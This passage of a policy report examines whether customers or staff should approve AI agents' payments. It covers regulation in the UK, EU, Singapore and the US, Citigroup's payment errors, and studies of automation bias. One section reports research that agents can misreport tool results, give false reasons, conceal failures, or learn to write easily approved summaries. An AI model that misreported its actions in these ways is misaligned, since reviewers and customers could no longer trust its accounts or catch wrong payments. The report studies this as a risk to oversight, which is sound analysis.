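None of these studies of reviewers concerns payments, and no public study appears to have followed customers as they approved agent payments over months, so the results may not fully apply here. The homeowner approves a £12,000 transfer perhaps once a year, with her own money, and has little chance to form a habit of tapping "approve" without reading. An employee in the property company's accounts department who releases payments every day is more like the developers.

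### Feeling in control and being protected

A customer can feel in control of an agent and be happy to use it, yet have little protection against a wrong payment. Deloitte's question about anxiety concerns the feeling of control, and the FCA's question about likely use measures willingness to adopt. To measure protection, researchers would have to show people wrong payments and count how many they stop.

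Pressing buttons can produce the feeling without much checking. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee agents, described approving actions and asking for fixes while paying attention only to whether the final result seemed to work. Sometimes this was a deliberate choice to save time, and sometimes they didn't notice that they had stopped checking. The student experiment hints at a similar gap. The wish to be asked was much stronger for the email than for the other tasks, but the wish to check the result by hand was not significantly stronger. (With 20 students, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference.)

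Approval can still stop some unwanted actions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents sometimes tried to do more than they should. People who worked with a human-in-the-loop system refused about 60% of the overreaching actions it showed them, approving 96 of 238. In an initial sample of 94 people, those who wrote their own rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the human-in-the-loop group. Only 16 people in that sample wrote rules, so the size of the gap is uncertain, and the experiment was not about payments.

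Higher adoption can also offset some of the protection that approval provides. If the FCA percentages accurately predict behaviour, 200 out of 1,000 bank customers would use an agent without approval, and 300 would use one with it. If each makes ten large transfers a year through the agent and one in 500 is wrong, there would be four wrong transfers a year without approval and six with it. Customers would have to stop a third of the wrong transfers to bring the total back to four. This comparison slightly understates the benefit of approval, because the extra 100 customers would otherwise make their own transfers and get some of those wrong too.

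Customers may want approval partly because they doubt that anyone will compensate them if an agent makes a mistake. Only 39% of Blackbox's respondents trusted existing rules to cover them in that case, and Blackbox describes the approval step as "insurance". Unlike insurance, though, approval doesn't compensate a customer who approves a wrong payment. Clear rules on protection, the most popular item on the FCA's list, would address the worry more directly.

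Other customers think they are better protected than they are. In the FCA survey, only 40% of respondents knew that they would have no formal route to complain if they took investment advice from a general-purpose AI tool such as ChatGPT and it went wrong. Among people who already used AI for their finances, 41% wrongly believed they would have such a route, about twice the share among all respondents.

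The same mistake was common among people who were willing to do without approval. Yonder found that among regular AI users who trust AI to avoid misleading them or to admit when it doesn't know something, 51% would use the autonomous version, compared with 21% of regular users without that trust. They were also more likely to think they could complain about bad advice (39% compared with 18%). A bank that lets customers switch off approval requests should therefore expect many who do so to overestimate their rights, and could explain those rights on the screen where customers make that choice.

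## What regulators require of approval for agent payments

Whether the law requires an agent to ask a customer before it pays depends on where the customer lives. In the UK and the EU, customers normally have to authenticate each payment they start online, so a person usually has to approve a large transfer. Singapore relies mainly on guidance, and the United States has no general rule that customers must authenticate each online payment. All four places allow at least some payments to be made with permission given in advance.

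Official statements also differ in force. A bank that breaks a binding rule risks a penalty. Guidance shows how a regulator expects firms to behave, and a speech shows only what an official thinks. Most of what regulators published about agents in 2026 was guidance or speeches, and the binding rules on authentication predate AI agents.

### Consent and authentication in the UK

UK law treats consent and authentication as separate steps. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, the homeowner's spring mandate could count as consent to invoices she had not yet seen. But when a customer starts an electronic payment, her bank must also apply strong customer authentication (SCA) unless an exemption covers the payment. SCA is designed for a customer who is present to enter a PIN or scan her fingerprint. An agent can therefore have the homeowner's permission to pay the builder and still be unable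 to complete the payment without her.

Mills sees a similar problem in open banking, the system through which customers let other firms see their accounts or send payments from them. Its consent model requires a person to click "approve", which doesn't suit an agent that acts over days or weeks. The bank needs to know whether the customer's permission is still valid and covers this payment. Mills points out that the UK has no standard framework for delegating that authority across different financial tasks.

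With a variable recurring payment, a customer authenticates once and sets limits on each payment and on the total over a period. A regulated firm can then send payments from her account within those limits without her authenticating again. UK customers have mainly used this to move money between their own accounts, but a new scheme began to extend it beyond that in 2026. A personal agent could plausibly make payments through such a firm.

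The payment company would still need someone responsible for agent payments. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard argues that this person needs an appropriate level of control over the system, which seems to conflict with the agent's autonomy. But control needn't mean approving each payment. For example, the manager of a direct debit system is responsible for millions of payments that nobody at the company looks at.

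### What the UK may change

The Treasury concedes in its *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (July 2026) that the 2017 regulations predate AI agents and may not fully accommodate them. In Question 15, it asks how the rules need to adapt, such as those on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments. The consultation closed on 6 October, and the Treasury had not published a response by early December.

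The UK Treasury has committed to revoking the strong customer authentication (SCA) regulations so that the Financial Conduct Authority can write "outcomes-based" rules, which specify what authentication must achieve and leave firms more choice of method. It cites a review that found SCA had reduced fraud but made paying more cumbersome. Under such rules, a bank might accept a signed mandate from an agent if the bank could show that fraud stayed low, although the Treasury doesn't say this.

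The Treasury also intends to create a legal right for variable recurring payments. In one version, a bank would have to let a payment firm set up a mandate for a series of payments. The scope is undecided, but the bank might then be unable to require its own approval screen for every payment in the series.

Pinsent Masons' *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like* suggests how the law could handle consent when a customer gives an agent a budget, such as £100 a month. The customer has authorised the budget but no specific payment, so regulators might ask whether she authorised the agent to act within that limit, and then whether each payment stayed within it. The law firm also expects rights to pause, cap or reverse what an agent does. These rules are a lawyer's predictions, and they would rely more on advance permission than on repeated approval.

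### What the FCA and the Bank of England have said

The FCA is preparing for agent payments but has not yet written rules for them. In March it said it would consider whether regulation needed to change to support them. Payment Expert (2026) called this a notable step beyond the FCA's usual practice of applying existing frameworks to new technology. In October the FCA announced plans for a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

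It has also worked with the regulators for competition, data protection and communications through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) sets out how existing law applies to personal agents. In November the four regulators wrote to ministers about what they expect of firms launching these agents.

The FCA published more specific guidance, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), on 24 November. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that firms should work out how to tell when they are dealing with an agent, what consents are in place and what the agent is allowed to do. They should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs, and what liabilities could follow. Responsibility stays with the regulated firm and its senior managers even if another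 company built the AI.

This guidance doesn't require a bank to have a person approve each payment. A bank could refuse agents' payments, accept them after the customer approves, or accept them under a mandate, as long as it complies with the authentication rules. A week later the FCA said that agents need clear limits to protect consumers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*). A mandate can set limits as easily as an approval gate can.

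Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in a speech quoted by Pinsent Masons that relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions was "unlikely to be realistic", and that more sophisticated governance might be needed. In another speech, Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, called for "the right human oversight" of agents, which a bank could provide in many ways. Neither speech changes anyone's legal duties.

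### What the Mills Review concludes about approval

The Mills review gives the fullest account of approval of these UK documents, but it only advises the FCA, whose board and executives decide what to adopt. It calls for stronger controls on high-value actions, but lists approval beforehand as only one of three roles for a human, alongside supervising the system while it works and reviewing exceptions. The choice should depend on how risky the action is and whether it can be reversed.

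Mills calls human oversight "not a simple safeguard". A reviewer can add judgement and accountability, but oversight weakens when reviewers are overloaded, lack the right information or trust the model too readily. To satisfy Mills, a firm therefore has to say what the reviewer is expected to do, what they see, when they can intervene and how it records their objections, not just that a person is "in the loop".

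The review also checks existing UK rules against its five roles for the human. The Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives personally accountable, works well while the human is an operator, a collaborator or a consultant, but can work less well once the human becomes an approver. The Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, gets harder to apply at about the same point, because firms struggle to show that customers understood and consented.

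An approver still signs off the key steps, but Mills explains that approval means relying more on the permissions and safeguards that somebody set beforehand. For example, a homeowner who approves a £12,000 transfer depends on an earlier decision about what her screen would show her.

Mills also argues that if a bank can't tell who would pay for a mistake by another company's agent, it is rational for the bank to protect itself by making the customer confirm every step. Some approval requests may therefore exist because the law on who bears losses is unclear, and clearer law could remove them without making anyone less safe.

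Mills proposes that the FCA lead work on a common framework. Agents would need valid instructions, a link to an identified customer, and mandates that a firm can verify, with a stated scope, limits and a means of revocation. Mills would build these standards into open finance, which extends open banking to products such as savings and insurance, but acknowledges that open finance may develop more slowly than AI. Mills is more cautious about the FCA's own work, where agents could prepare supervisory actions but a human supervisor would approve them.

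### How EU law links an approval to a payment

The UK's authentication rules come from the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) and its technical standards, so most of what follows applies in both the UK and the EU. Strong customer authentication (SCA) applies when a payer accesses her account online, starts an electronic payment, or takes any other remote action that carries a risk of fraud. To apply dynamic linking to a remote payment, the bank shows the payer the amount and the payee, generates an authentication code specific to both, and rejects the code if either one changes.

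Suppose the homeowner lived in Dublin and asked her agent to buy a roof window from whichever of two shops first cut its price below €850. She could not authenticate a payment to "whichever shop", because the authentication code must be linked to a specific payee. If she pays by card and doesn't know the final price, she can authenticate a maximum amount for the card issuer to block on her account. Each authentication covers only one shop, so she would have to authenticate twice to cover both.

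Dynamic linking lets a payer authenticate a batch of payments once, without considering each one separately, if the authentication code is specific to the total and to the listed payees. The accounts employee with 80 payments to release before lunch could comply with a single authentication.

The standards also contain exemptions, several of which an agent could use:

| Exemption from SCA | Main conditions | What an agent might pay for |
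|---|---|---|
| Small remote payments | Up to €30 each, until the payments since the last authentication reach a total of €100 or a count of five | Coffee and bus tickets |
| Low-risk remote payments | Up to €500, if the payment firm's fraud rate is low enough | A €400 appliance from a familiar shop |
| Recurring payments | Same amount and same payee, after the customer authenticates the first | Rent |
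| Trusted payees | The customer authenticates when she adds the payee to a list | The builder's invoice |
| Secure corporate processes | Business payers only, and the national regulator must be satisfied with the security | A company's supplier payments |

A customer whose agent buys a €4 coffee every working day would have to authenticate about once a week if her bank counts payments, or about once every five weeks if it counts the total spent. The exemption for trusted payees has no maximum amount. If the homeowner has put the builder on her list, her bank may let a €12,000 transfer to him go through without SCA. The bank can still require it, and many banks probably would for that sum.

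Existing law therefore doesn't treat high value as the only reason to involve a person. A €600 purchase from a new shop may require SCA while a much larger payment to a trusted builder does not. The list of trusted payees, like a mandate that names the builder's account, protects against a forged invoice but not against the forgotten deposit.

### Why an agent fits neither kind of payment

EU law doesn't require strong customer authentication (SCA) when the merchant, rather than the payer, starts a payment. A customer authenticates when she agrees online to an arrangement such as a gym membership, and the merchant can then collect payments without her.

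A payment that an agent makes while its owner is asleep doesn't fit well as either payer-initiated or merchant-initiated. The agent acts for the owner, which suggests that she started the payment and has to authenticate it, but she isn't there to do so. Calling the payment merchant-initiated would avoid that problem, but the merchant would have to trigger the payment itself under an existing agreement with her, and a shop the agent has just found has no such agreement.

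The bank also cannot just hand authentication to the agent's provider. Banks already let phone wallets check a customer's fingerprint for them, but the customer still has to provide it. Pinsent Masons suggests that regulators could write standards for delegated authority, or recognise a token limited in time and scope that the customer creates when she links her agent. If a bank relied on such a token today for a €12,000 transfer to a new payee, it would have to find an exemption or argue that the customer's original authentication covered that amount and payee.

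### The EU's new Payment Services Regulation

The EU is replacing PSD2 with a Payment Services Regulation, which will apply directly in every member state, and a companion directive, PSD3. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, reached a provisional agreement on both in November 2025. The Treasury still described the agreement as provisional in July 2026. PSD2 continued to govern EU payments in December 2026 because the regulation gives firms a long transition period after it enters into force.

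The regulation keeps strong customer authentication (SCA). The European Commission's original 2023 proposal also specified that, for merchant-initiated payments, the customer authenticates when she sets up the mandate remotely, and later collections don't need SCA. It would have given her the same eight-week refund right as for direct debits. It would also have let both authentication factors come from the same category, such as two things the customer knows, as long as they remain independent. That could help a customer without a smartphone, but it wouldn't make an agent the payer.

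The Commission wrote that proposal before agents could buy much, and it has no separate category for payments that the payer's own software starts in her absence. PSD3 mainly concerns the licensing and supervision of payment firms, and the AI Act doesn't set out how a customer gives software authority to spend her money. Mills's report that the EU is addressing the authorisation of agents through the AI Act and PSD3 therefore seems overstated.

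### Whether the AI Act and the GDPR require a person

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The Act lists many of these by use, including assessing whether a person is creditworthy and pricing life or health insurance. Making payments isn't on the list. If the homeowner borrows €12,000 for the roof, the lender's credit-scoring model is probably high-risk, but sending the money to the builder doesn't by itself make an agent high-risk.

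Even for high-risk systems, Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. Providers must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. They must also help those people stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available information shows it is wrong. Article 14 comes close to requiring approval for one use, remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

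The rules for the listed high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027. An EU bank therefore can't currently cite Article 14 as a legal reason to make customers approve agents' payments.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Paying €12,000 is significant, but the provision is hard to apply here because the agent is carrying out the homeowner's own wishes. It applies more clearly when a bank automatically closes her account or a lender automatically refuses her a loan.

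Even if a court did apply Article 22 to her agent, the law would allow solely automated decisions if she had explicitly consented or if they were necessary for a contract with her. The company responsible would then have to offer safeguards, including ways for her to get a human to intervene and to contest the decision. She would usually use these only after the payment, which would be little help if an instant transfer had already gone to a criminal. Article 22 protects only individuals, so the property company couldn't use it.

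EU data protection authorities say in their guidance that a company can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR through token human involvement, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The UK has since replaced its version of Article 22 with one that permits more automated decisions but keeps safeguards such as the right to human intervention.

### Singapore's checkpoints

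Singapore comes closest to recommending human approval for agent payments. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, advises organisations to define significant checkpoints where an agent needs human approval. It suggests checkpoints for high-stakes actions, unusual behaviour and irreversible actions, such as making payments. It also says users should be able to set their own checkpoints, such as approval for purchases above a certain amount.

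The same framework describes continuous human oversight of everything an agent does as impractical at scale. Its checkpoints are consistent with this, because the organisation chooses a few steps for people to check and monitors the rest by other means. The framework covers the whole economy and is voluntary, so a bank doesn't break the law by letting an agent pay a bill without human approval.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore's (MAS) 2021 technology risk guidelines advise financial firms to have customers digitally sign certain risky actions, including high-value transfers, registering a new payee and changing transfer limits. MAS sets no figure for "high-value". The advice on transfer limits is useful for agent payments, because a customer who raises her agent's cap from £300 to £15,000 takes a bigger risk than she does with most single payments.

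MAS has also been writing broader guidelines on AI risk, which would cover AI agents. It consulted on a draft from November 2025 to the end of January 2026 and proposed giving firms 12 months to comply once it issued the final version. On that timetable, firms would not have to meet the guidelines before 2027. Mills classes Singapore's approach as voluntary and notes that it relies on trust between officials and industry. But banks there tend to take MAS guidance seriously, since MAS can consider it when judging how well a firm manages risk.

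SAFR, the Monetary Authority of Singapore's scheme for agents inside financial firms, sends only some proposed payments to a person. Singapore's general recommendation that a person approve irreversible actions is therefore stricter than SAFR.

### The United States

No federal rule in the United States specifically requires a person to approve an AI agent's payments. Mills describes the American approach to AI as decentralised, with light federal regulation, varied and changing state laws, and financial regulators who generally rely on existing frameworks.

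Those frameworks accept advance permission for some payments. Under Regulation E, a consumer can authorise recurring transfers from her account with a signature or an electronic equivalent, without having to approve each one. If the amount varies, she normally has a right to ten days' notice, although she can agree to be told only about amounts outside a chosen range. She can also stop a transfer by telling her bank at least three business days before it is due. Since these rules cover payments at substantially regular intervals, they suit an agent that pays a monthly electricity bill better than one that pays a builder whenever he sends an invoice.

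American banks don't have to apply an equivalent of SCA to every online payment. In 2021 the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, a joint body of banking supervisors, advised them to match authentication to the risk, and to use several factors or controls of similar strength where a single factor such as a password is inadequate. A bank could ask customers to approve each large transfer or rely on other checks it considers equally strong.

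Supervisors have issued little guidance specifically on agents. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation revised their guidance on model risk, which covers how banks test and challenge their models. They excluded generative and agentic AI because the technology is new and changing quickly. Banks still have to manage the risks of an agent, but the guidance sets no specific standard for when a person should step in.

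The restrictions that four large financial firms announced in October were therefore company policies. When Brian Moynihan called for a human to approve money leaving a customer's account, he was describing what Bank of America wanted, not what a regulator had ordered.

### Whether regulators prefer approval before action

Suppose the homeowner lived in each of these places in turn and her agent prepared the same payment to the builder, in local currency.

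| Where she lives | Does a person have to approve it? | Force of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| UK | She has to authenticate it, unless an exemption or an existing payment arrangement covers it | Binding |
| EU | The same, under PSD2 | Binding |
| Singapore | Guidance recommends her approval | Mostly non-binding |
| United States | No general requirement, so the bank's procedures largely decide | Guidance on authentication, with binding rules for some recurring transfers |

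The claim that regulators prefer approval before action is partly right for this payment, because it is large and hard to reverse, and officials in the UK and Singapore favour stronger checks for such payments. The claim is much weaker for the agent's other 59 payments that month. Breeden doubts that people can be in the loop for everything, Singapore's framework makes the same point, and the Treasury is planning a legal basis for more payments under mandates.

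Lawmakers introduced strong customer authentication (SCA) mainly to stop criminals using other people's accounts, so it is not clearly better evidence for the claim, even though it is binding and applies before the money moves. SCA requires the bank to confirm that the homeowner is there and to show her the amount and the payee. It does not require the bank to show her the invoice or require her to read it.

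The FCA, MAS and US supervisors all expect a bank to be responsible for the systems it uses, including those it bought from someone else. They also tend to match controls to risk. None of them has set a common sum above which a person must approve an agent's payment, so firms have to choose their own thresholds and justify them.

Regulators differ over who decides when a person must approve an agent's payment. EU lawmakers tied the customer's action to each individual payment and wrote detailed exceptions. The UK inherited that system and now wants to give the FCA more freedom to change it. Singapore's authorities suggest where checkpoints should go but let firms decide. American supervisors have so far given banks even more discretion.

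A bank that operates in all four jurisdictions could apply the strictest rules everywhere and ask for approval of every payment. That would simplify its compliance, but Mills's warning about overloaded reviewers would apply to its customers. It could instead ask for approval of the builder's invoice but not the coffee, which would fit the direction of policy in the UK and Singapore. In Dublin, though, the homeowner might still have to approve the coffee with her fingerprint about once a week.

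## Whether reviewers catch wrong payments

An approval gate is worth more if the reviewer notices mistakes. The detection rate is the share of wrong payments that a reviewer stops. Asking the homeowner about a £12,000 transfer was worth £10.80 on average, assuming she would stop half of the wrong transfers. If she stopped only one in ten, asking her would be worth £2.16.

No public study seems to have measured how often reviewers catch wrong payments that AI agents prepare. The nearest evidence is about bank staff, people checking other kinds of AI work, and customers who see a warning before they pay.

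### Three mistakes at Citigroup

Some of the best-documented errors happened at Citigroup, one of the largest US banks. No AI agent was involved, but the errors are still a useful test because the staff were professionals, the sums were enormous, and in two cases a colleague had to check the entry.

In August 2020 Citigroup was administering a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. It meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest but sent about $900 million, as Lake (2025) recounts in *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning*. According to the trial court's findings, the easiest way to pay the interest in the bank's loan software was to enter a repayment of the whole loan and divert the principal to an internal account. Diverting the principal required filling in three fields, but the employee who entered the payment filled in only one. A second employee checked the entry and a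 manager gave final approval. Both saw the internal account in the field for principal and believed that was enough to keep the principal in the bank. The software warned that money would leave the bank, but the warning gave no amount, and the staff were expecting the interest to go out.

If two checkers each catch four errors in five, and their mistakes are unrelated, one error in 25 gets past both. At Citigroup, the two checkers had the same wrong belief about the software, so the second check added no protection.

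Staff found the mistake when they reviewed the transactions the next day. Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million, and in February 2021 the trial court ruled that they could. An appeals court overturned that ruling in September 2022, calling the result a "huge windfall" for the lenders, as Hill (2022) reports in *2nd Circ. Gives Citi Win In $500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight*. By December the bank had settled with all ten lenders in the dispute, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*. The bank needed more than two years of litigation to limit its loss, and a homeowner who had paid a stranger could hardly afford that.

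The second case was a share trade in which the trader checked their own entry and missed the error. On 2 May 2022, a trader in Citigroup's London business wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the dollar value, which created an order for $444 billion of shares. To confirm the size, the trader looked at a field that normally shows the units multiplied by the index price. A price feed was unavailable that morning, so the software used a price of −1 and the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

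A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, only 18 of them visible without scrolling. The trader did not read the full list and overrode every warning that the software allowed a trader to override. The trader then clicked "OK" in a final box to confirm an order worth about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended sum.

Fixed limits had already removed $248 billion from the order, and the trading system suspended most of the rest once selling began. Eleven minutes after the pop-up appeared, the trader opened a separate risk report, saw a position that made no sense, and went back to find the error. By the time the trader cancelled the order, the bank had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million. A team meant to provide independent monitoring of trading raised the alarm 20 minutes later. The FCA concluded that a fixed limit on the whole order would have prevented the incident.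 Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of UK banks, added £33.9 million, according to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024).

The largest error occurred in April 2024, when Citigroup credited a customer's account in Brazil with $81 trillion instead of $280, and a second official assigned to check the transaction missed the mistake. A sanctions check had blocked the payment and then cleared it, but it remained stuck, so an employee had to enter it by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The amount field already contained 15 zeros, and the employee didn't delete them, according to The Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025), which carried a Financial Times investigation.

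A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the entry posted, and the bank reversed the entry several hours later. No money left the bank. Citigroup told Lake that it could not have executed a payment of that size and that other controls would have stopped the money from leaving. News reports don't describe what the second official saw on screen, but the official probably never compared the two amounts, since nobody who read both could mistake $81 trillion for $280.

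In all three cases, somebody eventually found the error in a record other than the one on the approval screen: a list of the previous day's transactions, a risk report, or the account balances. The homeowner's equivalent is her bank statement, which usually comes too late to undo an instant transfer.

### Automation bias and inattention

The trader showed automation bias by trusting a number that software had calculated, even though correct numbers were on the same screen. The standard theory of this bias comes from Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review of research on pilots and other people who work with automated systems.

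They distinguish two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's wrong advice. The homeowner makes an omission error if she doesn't notice that the builder's account number has changed because the agent didn't mention it. She makes a commission error if the agent tells her that the new account is genuine and she pays despite an email from the builder warning of fraud.

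Inattention is a simpler problem than trusting the agent too much. Suppose a builder invoices a homeowner for £10,000 and her AI agent drafts a payment of £12,000. If she is in a hurry and approves it without opening the invoice, she would have missed the same mistake in a draft from a person. If she opens the invoice, sees £10,000, and approves the payment anyway because she assumes the agent knows about a later bill, she has paid attention but given the agent's figure too much weight. More time would help in the first case but might not in the second.

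Parasuraman and Manzey argue that complacency and automation bias overlap. Someone who trusts a machine may look less often for evidence against it, or may look at the evidence without taking it in. They found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals, and concluded that training or instructions could not reliably prevent it. The finding about teams suggests that requiring a second signature may not solve the problem. More recent research suggests that the strength of the bias varies with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

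Researchers can separate automation bias from ordinary error by comparing how people judge the same cases with and without the machine's advice. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that clinicians working alone correctly judged about 62% of a set of cases that an AI had got wrong, compared with about 50% when they had the AI's advice. The clinicians would have made most of these errors without the AI, but its advice added about 12 errors per 100 judgements. Similarly, if the homeowner would miss a forged invoice half the time when making the payment herself, only the misses beyond that are due to the agent.

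### What happens when people check an AI's work

Some experiments count how often people abandon their own answer for a wrong one. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether more than 25% of the cells in a tissue sample were tumour cells, then saw an AI's estimate. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), and good advice led them to correct a wrong one in another 29. Time pressure did not make the experts abandon correct judgements more often, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

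*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used a similar design to compare the general public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. Both groups identified aircraft and could change their answers after seeing a suggestion. The public switched to a wrong AI suggestion 9.0% of the time, and the cadets 3.9%. The cadets may have been better trained, more motivated or just different people, but the gap suggests that the choice of reviewer matters.

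These low rates are less reassuring than they look because they don't measure the share of AI errors that people missed. The pathologists' 560 assessments include many in which the AI was right, and the aircraft experiment did not count people who overlooked something the AI had failed to mention. Participants in both studies also answered before they saw the AI's suggestion, but the homeowner usually sees the agent's draft first.

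The programming experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* comes closer to measuring a detection rate. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python asked an AI agent to write short pieces of code. In two of each person's six tasks, the agent delivered code with a hidden error that passed the automatic checks. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Even so, participants fixed the error in 28 of 71 attempts, or 39%.

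Few of the failures came from doing nothing. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| What the participant did | Attempts, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the compulsory one | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed two more errors in other ways.) The biggest drop is between the first two rows, where people reran an example they already had or asked the agent to "check" its own code. The homeowner would be doing the same kind of thing if she confirmed the date and amount of a payment whose account number was wrong, or asked the agent whether it was sure. In five attempts, people produced evidence of the error but didn't recognise it.

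Participants also judged their own success poorly. In 34 of the 43 attempts where they missed the error, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. A bank that asked customers "are you sure?" would probably hear "yes" from many who were about to pay the wrong person. Time spent on the task was a better sign of success. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the error and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though some of that difference may be the time it took to fix the code.

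Skill helped, but not enough to make review reliable. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden errors and advanced programmers 57%, although the groups had only six and seven people. The type of error mattered more. Participants caught 75% of the errors in a billing task, where the agent had ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, but only 8% in another task. A single detection rate for wrong payments would hide similar differences between types of error, such as an extra zero and a forged invoice.

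In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used a simulated assistant for six everyday tasks, including a currency exchange and a $12,000 credit card repayment. Some participants approved or corrected each action before the assistant took it, while others let it run by itself. Some could also edit its plan beforehand.

The currency task required two trades, but the assistant's plan combined them into one step, so the assistant made only one. Nobody who had to accept the plan as written got the right result. When the researchers later asked these participants whether they trusted the assistant to have done the job correctly, 44% of those who had approved each action said no, compared with 48% of those who had approved nothing. More than half of the approvers therefore trusted an assistant that had left out a trade. Each action they approved looked fine, and nothing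 on the screen drew attention to the missing trade.

In the card repayment task, people who approved each action were slightly better at telling right results from wrong ones (83% compared with 78%), but the difference was not statistically significant. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5, a very old model now. A current model would make fewer mistakes of this kind, but people wouldn't necessarily be better at spotting the ones that remain. Participants also had little at stake, since a correct result earned them only a 5p bonus.

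The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Approving a payment usually takes one tap, but rejecting a payment to a builder, for example, may mean writing to the builder, finding the old quote and starting again.

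### Why an agent's work is harder to check

Bank staff who check a colleague's entry can often go back to the document the colleague used. When an agent makes the payment, the reviewer may have to work out what happened from the agent's own description. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents make human review harder. Their position paper draws on earlier research and reports no new experiment.

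The agent may give the reviewer a false account of what it did. Agents can misreport what a tool returned, give reasons that did not affect what they did, or write reports that conceal a failure. The homeowner's agent might tell her that it compared the account number with the builder's last invoice when it had not. Her bank can show her the real amount and payee, but it has no record of whether the agent made the comparison.

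In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to use an agent that browses the web. One participant's agent was meant to add a pizza to an online basket. According to its log, it had added three items. The participant read the log and believed it, but the basket contained only two. In another task, participants and the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and they got it wrong in ten of twelve attempts.

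The reviewer also tends to see the agent's answer before working out her own, which makes her more likely to agree with it. If the homeowner started from the builder's quote, she would subtract the £2,000 deposit and arrive at £10,000. If she starts from the agent's draft payment of £12,000, she may only ask whether that sounds right for a roof, and it does because it was the quoted price.

An agent may take many steps to prepare a payment, and an early mistake affects every later step. Suppose an agent takes ten steps and gets each right 99% of the time. If any mistake spoils the result and mistakes are independent, about one payment in ten will be wrong. (Real agents can correct some of their own mistakes, so the true rate may be lower.) To find the mistake, a reviewer would have to check all ten steps, which could take longer than making the payment.

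A summary saves the reviewer time but can leave out the step that went wrong. In the last of three studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly improved, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. Each study had only 12 participants, so a modest gain in accuracy could easily have gone unnoticed.

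Mitchell and colleagues also warn that poor review could make agents worse. If developers count each approval as a success and train on it, an agent could learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired reviewers approve. Mitchell and colleagues give no evidence that this has happened to payment agents.

One objection they discuss is that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while people using an agent have to authorise its actions, which requires following what it is doing. This reply is stronger for software projects than for payments, because a payment has only a few important details and people have decades of experience checking them. But the evidence that a payment is wrong may lie outside those details, such as in the builder's memory of which bank he uses.

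### Scam warnings and payee-name checks

Customers who make their own payments already get some help when they approve them. The largest UK banks introduced payee-name checks in 2020, and most others have since followed. The customer sees whether the name they entered matches, nearly matches or doesn't match the name on the account, and decides whether to continue.

The check should be very good at catching a mistyped account number, because a random stranger is unlikely to share the builder's name. SurePay, which supplies a similar check in the Netherlands, has credited it with a 67% fall in misdirected payments and an 81% fall in bank transfer fraud. But SurePay has a reason to credit its own product, and comparing fraud before and after a launch can't rule out other causes.

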